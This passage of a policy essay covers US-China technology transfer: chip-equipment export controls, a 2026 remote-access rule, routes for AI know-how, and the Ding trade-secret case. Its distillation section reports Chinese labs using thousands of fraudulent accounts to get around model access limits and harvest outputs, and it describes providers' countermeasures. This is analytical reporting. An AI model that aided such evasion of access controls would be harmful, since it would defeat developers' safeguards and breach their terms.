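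The same study advises more restraint in regulating deemed exports, the legal term for sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. Strict licensing can push foreign engineers out of American companies, and some would take home the unwritten know-how that the controls are supposed to protect.

### The argument for withholding equipment

If people and experience are so hard to control, a government might do better to control the machines they need. That is what Khan and Flynn propose, and their argument has four steps:

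1. China cannot make advanced chips without foreign machines. In 2020 it produced only about 2% of the world's chipmaking equipment.
2. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together sell more than 90% of that equipment, so they could cut off the supply if they acted together.
3. If they did, the machines China already owned would gradually wear out, and production would move to fabs in democracies. The toolmakers would lose little in the long run, because the world would need the same number of chips.
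4. China would then have to buy its advanced chips from democracies, which could refuse to supply its military and surveillance agencies.

China could respond to controls on chipmaking equipment by building its own machines, but Khan and Flynn thought its prospects were bleak, partly because it lacked experienced engineers. They estimated that withholding equipment would cut China's share of world chip capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% after adjusting for how advanced the chips are.

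The first step has held up best in lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*, CSET's July 2025 study of the equipment market, found that China gained almost nothing in lithography between 2019 and 2024, according to *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (Fang, 2025). The Netherlands had 79% of the lithography market and Japan had 17%. Even in a type of machine used for older chips, China's share was 4%.

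Chinese companies did better with other machines. Their market share rose from 2% to 7% in deposition tools, which lay down thin films of material. Their share had reached 11% in dry etching, which removes material, and nearly 11% in polishing, up from 1.5% a year earlier. These shares are still small, but well above the 2% that Khan and Flynn started from.

China has made some progress in lithography since then. In 2026 it began low-volume production of its own immersion machines, the type just below the most advanced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Their maker planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year. China also has a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the most advanced type, but the prototype has not yet produced any chips.

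Chinese fabs have also got more out of foreign machines than the manufacturers intended. An immersion machine can't print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC's engineers split each pattern across several and align them very precisely. With this technique, called multipatterning, SMIC made the 7-nanometre chip in a Huawei phone in 2023. (The number labels a generation of chips, and smaller means more advanced.) The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) notes that multipatterning is slow and expensive and sharply reduces yields. Every extra exposure is another step at which a chip can fail. But once engineers have learned the technique, they can use it on any suitable machine, so controls that allow sales of immersion machines don't prevent it.

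The 7-nanometre chip is consistent with Khan and Flynn's argument. They had expected the Dutch ban on EUV exports to stop China from going beyond that level, and they wanted governments to withhold immersion machines too, which governments largely didn't do. ASML sold most of the immersion machines it made in 2024 to China. The argument is weaker on politics, because it requires three governments to give up a large share of their toolmakers' current revenue at the same time, and two of them have been less willing than the third.

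Production estimates still support the claim that China depends on other countries for advanced chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, and a separate estimate of 800,000 that assumed Huawei would use stockpiled memory. The committee says American companies would produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year. Even the higher Huawei estimate is less than 6% of that number, and Huawei's chips are less powerful.

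Khan and Flynn also wanted democracies to keep selling advanced chips to China for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese fabs wouldn't gain the business. Since 2022 the United States has done nearly the reverse, restricting the best AI chips while leaving many chipmaking machines on sale. This policy gives Chinese chip designers customers who can't buy the foreign product, and lets Chinese fabs buy much of the equipment they need to make those designers' chips.

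### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

The main objection to the controls is that they make China build what it would otherwise have bought. CSIS thinks the controls have hurt Chinese chipmakers, but warns that they could also drive China to breakthroughs of its own while American companies lose the sales that pay for their research. It also notes that China's national chip funds had put only about 4% of their money into equipment, perhaps because officials assumed they could always buy it abroad. If so, easy access to foreign machines helped keep Chinese toolmakers weak.

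CSET also expects the controls to push Chinese fabs to rely on domestic toolmakers and develop machines with them. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report concluding that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions.

Supporters of the controls reply that China had decided on self-reliance long before they took effect. The House Select Committee on the CCP points to a 2015 Chinese roadmap that called for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The committee adds that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can usefully spend, so tighter controls would not bring them much more.

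This reply is right about the government's ambitions but overlooks the fabs' incentives. Beijing wanted Chinese machines in 2015, but SMIC kept buying ASML's because they were better. A fab that can't buy the better machine has to accept the worse one, and its engineers spend their time helping the supplier improve it. Toolmakers acquire know-how this way, so the controls probably do speed them up, though it's hard to tell by how much. The first domestic immersion machines came about a year later than the roadmap had planned, but without the controls they might have come later still.

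Faster progress by Chinese toolmakers does not by itself make the controls a mistake. If China had been able to buy EUV machines since 2019, it would almost certainly be making more and better chips today. The controls give the United States and its allies a larger lead now, at the risk of losing their leverage over China sooner. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the next few years matter compared with the years after them.

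### The November 2026 rule

The newest controls are mainly about access to computing power. Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity remotely was not an export, according to the legal briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips.

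The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need one, unless they have American headquarters.

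The new rule also concerns foreign foundries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how chips made by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, reached Huawei through intermediaries. The United States responded in January 2025 by telling foundries to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives foundries fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

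The new US rule tightening Chinese chip companies' access to overseas foundries could increase know-how inside China. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI chip designers were still using Samsung and TSMC. Caixin expects the rule to hurt Chinese developers of AI models but benefit Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers. If the designers move their orders to SMIC, its engineers will get more of the practice that raises yields.

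Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how different policies would change the computing gap, the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. In one scenario, the United States lets Chinese firms rent computing power through American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws its licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from 6x to 12x. By 2030 the gap depends heavily on how many chips China can make itself.

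| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output stays weak | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through American cloud companies | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

These figures allow a rough test of the self-reliance objection. Suppose it is entirely correct, so that Chinese output stays weak under the open policy and grows strongly under strict enforcement. The gap in 2030 is then 5x under either policy, but with enforcement the United States has a much larger lead in the years before. If Chinese output would be the same under both policies, enforcement leaves a larger gap in 2030 as well.

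The objection has more force after 2030. Under the open policy, American companies would control some of the computing power that Chinese firms use, and Washington could cut it off. Under strict enforcement with strong Chinese output, much more of that computing power would come from chips made in Chinese fabs, whose engineers would by then have years of extra practice. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely, and that China will pursue self-reliance regardless.

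## How AI know-how reaches China and whether any of it is forced

Most of the AI know-how that reaches China from abroad probably gets there without anyone breaking a law. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, a CSET study by Hannas and Chang (2019), bases this view on a survey of Chinese-language sources such as ministry plans, recruitment notices and conference announcements. It sorts the routes into three classes.

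Legal transfers, such as buying a company, enrolling at an American university or signing a joint research agreement, break no law in the country the technology comes from. Illegal transfers include hacking, breach of contract and theft by insiders. Extralegal transfers go through unscrutinised organisations, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given transfer was lawful. These organisations include technology transfer centres, subsidised business parks for scholars returning from abroad, and talent programmes. Some talent programmes let a scientist keep a job overseas and send information to China.

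Hannas and Chang concluded that the "main practices enabling AI-related transfers are not illegal". This depends partly on where they looked, because they excluded documented espionage, and open routes such as a recruitment fair in Guangzhou are easier to find than hacking. But the open routes were certainly large. One exchange association under government guidance listed some 6,570 transfers of foreign expertise in all fields on its website. Chinese investors also made 641 investments, worth $19 billion, in American AI, robotics and virtual-reality companies between 2012 and mid-2017.

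In the study's one short passage on forced transfer, Hannas and Chang write that China expects multinationals with research centres there to share technology in return for market access. They list AI labs belonging to Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, but describe no case of these companies giving up AI technology under pressure. They also count trade-for-technology agreements as legal transfers because they break no American law, regardless of what China promised when it joined the WTO.

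They doubted that persuasion or penalties would make China give up these practices, which work well and have few drawbacks for it. They also rejected the idea that China was a copycat that would always trail more open societies. Part of that argument relies on broad claims about Chinese and Western styles of thinking, which are weak evidence, but China's research record since then supports the conclusion.

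Hannas and Chang made five recommendations to the US government:

- Collect far more data on transfers.
- Set standards for judging which transfers benefit the United States.
- Explain American concerns to companies, universities and foreign governments.
- Help foreign AI researchers to stay in the country.
- Expand American science and technology.

They did not propose a list of banned technologies. If most transfers are legal and many go unseen, a government needs to find out what is being transferred before it can write a useful ban.

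### The diplomats' wish list

China's science ministry has more than 140 science diplomats, who look for foreign technology that Chinese companies might want and publish what they find in a monthly bulletin. In *China's Foreign Technology Wish List*, Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021) collected every entry from 2015 to 2020 and counted 642 projects, which belonged to 335 companies, universities and other targets in 37 countries. The descriptions of 171 projects mentioned AI or related terms. Russia had the most projects, with 112, and only about 12% of the total were American.

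To see whether China got what officials wanted in the bulletin, the researchers checked 30 randomly chosen companies from its 2015 and 2016 entries. Fourteen had partnered with a Chinese firm or exposed their technology in some other way, eight had not, and there was too little information about the other eight.

Fourteen is a generous count because it includes an Austrian company that had presented an aircraft concept at a Shanghai air show more than three years before the diplomats listed it, and a British company whose software developer took an e-commerce job in Shenzhen. The study also has no comparison group. Many foreign companies do business in China, so some of the fourteen would probably have found Chinese partners without a diplomat's help. Fedasiuk and colleagues call the list "a signal of intent, not capability".

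Little on the list looks forced, because many of the companies wanted money or customers. Senstone, a start-up with an AI voice recorder, was trying to raise $2 million when the Houston consulate reported on it in June 2018. It began manufacturing in Shenzhen that summer.

Fedasiuk and colleagues connect the diplomats with coercion. They cite a consulate report on a joint venture that would own all of the intellectual property in China of Carmell Therapeutics, an American biotechnology company. The terms are demanding, but Fedasiuk and colleagues say the report sets out the conditions on which Carmell would form the venture, and an ordinary sale could equally have such conditions.

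### Papers, models and people

AI know-how spreads more easily than chip know-how, which is tied to particular machines and the people who run them. This is because AI researchers publish so much of their work, and a paper can describe a new training method well enough for a competent team anywhere to try it. Many developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so anyone can download, run and retrain these open-weight models. American export controls exempt published information, so nobody needs a licence to send the papers or the models to China.

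Companies keep other things secret, such as their training data, the software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and their knowledge of what failed. Much of this reaches other companies only when people change jobs. An engineer who spent months on a training run that went wrong can save the next employer from repeating it. Foreign labs in China spread experience in the same way. Microsoft has run a research lab in Beijing since 1998, and its researchers are free to leave for a Chinese competitor.

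Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, has no close equivalent in chipmaking. A company that wants its model to be better at fixing software can collect a stronger model's solutions to many programming problems and train its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns what is visible in the answers, such as how to divide a task into steps or when to run a test.

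The company doesn't get the stronger model's weights or training data, or the engineering behind them. Its model also learns little about tasks that nobody gave the stronger one. The company still needs a capable model to start with, chips to train it on and engineers who know how.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to them more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for almost 80%. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

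OpenAI made similar complaints. In February it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges grew over the year. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). Its September report put Alibaba's exchanges from May to July at more than 151 million. Either the traffic rose steeply in the summer or Anthropic had learned to recognise more of it.

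EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the September figures, which cover periods of very different lengths. Dividing each figure by the number of days it covers makes them easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges (at least) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
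| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. That rate is based on two weeks, so it may reflect a short burst.

The US government has taken the companies' side. A White House memo in April accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar (2026) reported that the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably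 aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

The agencies also argued that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' approach, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The published figures can't confirm this, because the number of exchanges isn't a measure of how much a model learned from them. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, which is small compared with the trillions used to train large models. But the last stages of training need far less data, and a stronger model's worked solutions are especially useful there. Distillation could therefore matter a lot for coding or reasoning even if it supplies a tiny part of the training data.

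At least one large Chinese developer, ByteDance, reportedly did without distillation. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state newspaper Global Times that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

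Tian is right that distillation is common. Anthropic and the US agencies accept that it is legitimate, and AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Anthropic and the agencies object to the use of false accounts and the evasion of access limits, and the technique's popularity doesn't excuse either. Fortune (2026) presents the accusation alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. American developers trained their models on large amounts of other people's writing without asking, so their contractual case is stronger than their moral one.

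The law offers AI developers limited help against distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation is not illegal. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation either. Developers can do more to protect themselves. Anthropic announced in October that, in early results, its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99% while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

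Those defences work less well against a company that buys other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop and reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut chip controls, because it lets Chinese developers build on American models' abilities. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so the controls limit that too. Both can be right, because good training examples let a laboratory get more out of each chip, but having more chips still helps.

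### The theft of Google's files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account. They described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, the kind of knowledge that companies rarely publish. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded another in Shanghai.

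In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence on that point but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

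The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing.

Prosecutors pointed out that Ding applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's city government and promised to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. Such a programme can reward a thief even if no official asked for the theft. Applying is lawful, and the programme's assessors may not know where an applicant's knowledge came from.

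In October the United States imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. The law behind the sanctions covers people who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The government could therefore use it even though the espionage counts had failed. Sanctions may make investors more careful, but they can't recover know-how that has already left. Ding copied files for almost a year, which suggests Google's own security had the best chance of preventing the loss.

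### Which routes are forced

Chinese officials can demand technology in exchange for market access only from a company that wants that access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so officials have no permit to withhold from it. Carmakers were in a very different position, because every large foreign manufacturer wanted Chinese customers. Officials could more plausibly pressure companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which do business in China.

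| Route | How China gets the know-how | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and open-weight models | Freely given | None |
| Researchers who move to China | Freely given | Immigration policy that helps them stay abroad |
| Part-time posts in talent programmes | Freely given by the researcher, sometimes against an employer's rules | Security and disclosure rules at companies and universities |
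| Foreign AI labs in China | Mostly freely given, but pressured if officials make it a condition of access | Trade law, where there is pressure |
| Licences and joint ventures | Sold, sometimes under pressure | Trade law for the pressure, export controls for sensitive technology |
| Distillation through false accounts | Taken in breach of contract | Company security |
| Confidential files | Stolen | Company security and prosecution |

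Trade law, the remedy on which the forced-transfer complaint was based, can be used against two of the seven routes, and only when officials apply pressure. Export controls on technical data can cover some licences and unpublished files. Controls on chips instead limit what Chinese developers can do with know-how they already have.

### What the United States gains from openness

The United States would also lose knowledge and people if it closed the legal routes. Hannas and Chang wanted foreign AI researchers to have a clear path to American citizenship, and Daniels (2023), in *CSET Analyses of China's Technology Policies and Ecosystem*, adds that the American chip industry especially needs foreign talent. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, argues that China's political controls already make foreign scientists hesitate about the country, and that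 the United States would waste this advantage with broad barriers of its own.

The exchange also brings more Chinese research to the United States than it once did. Daniels reports that the share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences with at least one Chinese author rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, and that China has produced more highly cited AI papers than the United States since 2016. In the Carnegie Endowment's sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States.

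Developers outside China use this work. DeepSeek published a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO in 2024, and university and company researchers in many countries have adopted it. Chinese open-weight models have also spread widely. A report described by The Washington Times (2026) treats their spread as a danger because other countries could come to depend on them. That worry would make little sense if the models were only poor copies of American ones.

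The case for openness applies to papers, students and joint research. It does not justify tolerating fake accounts or stolen files, which a government can act against without closing its universities to Chinese students.

### China's interest in protecting its own technology

China now also has technology worth protecting. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (June 2026) describes a Chinese team's draft restrictions on 63 technology sectors and notes that China may need a system to limit the outflow of critical technology.

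If China applied such restrictions to AI, they would have some of the same gaps as the American ones. They could not undo the release of papers and open-weight models that Chinese laboratories have already published. Unless they covered access to models through websites and apps, a foreign developer could also collect a Chinese model's answers and distil them without anyone needing a Chinese export licence.
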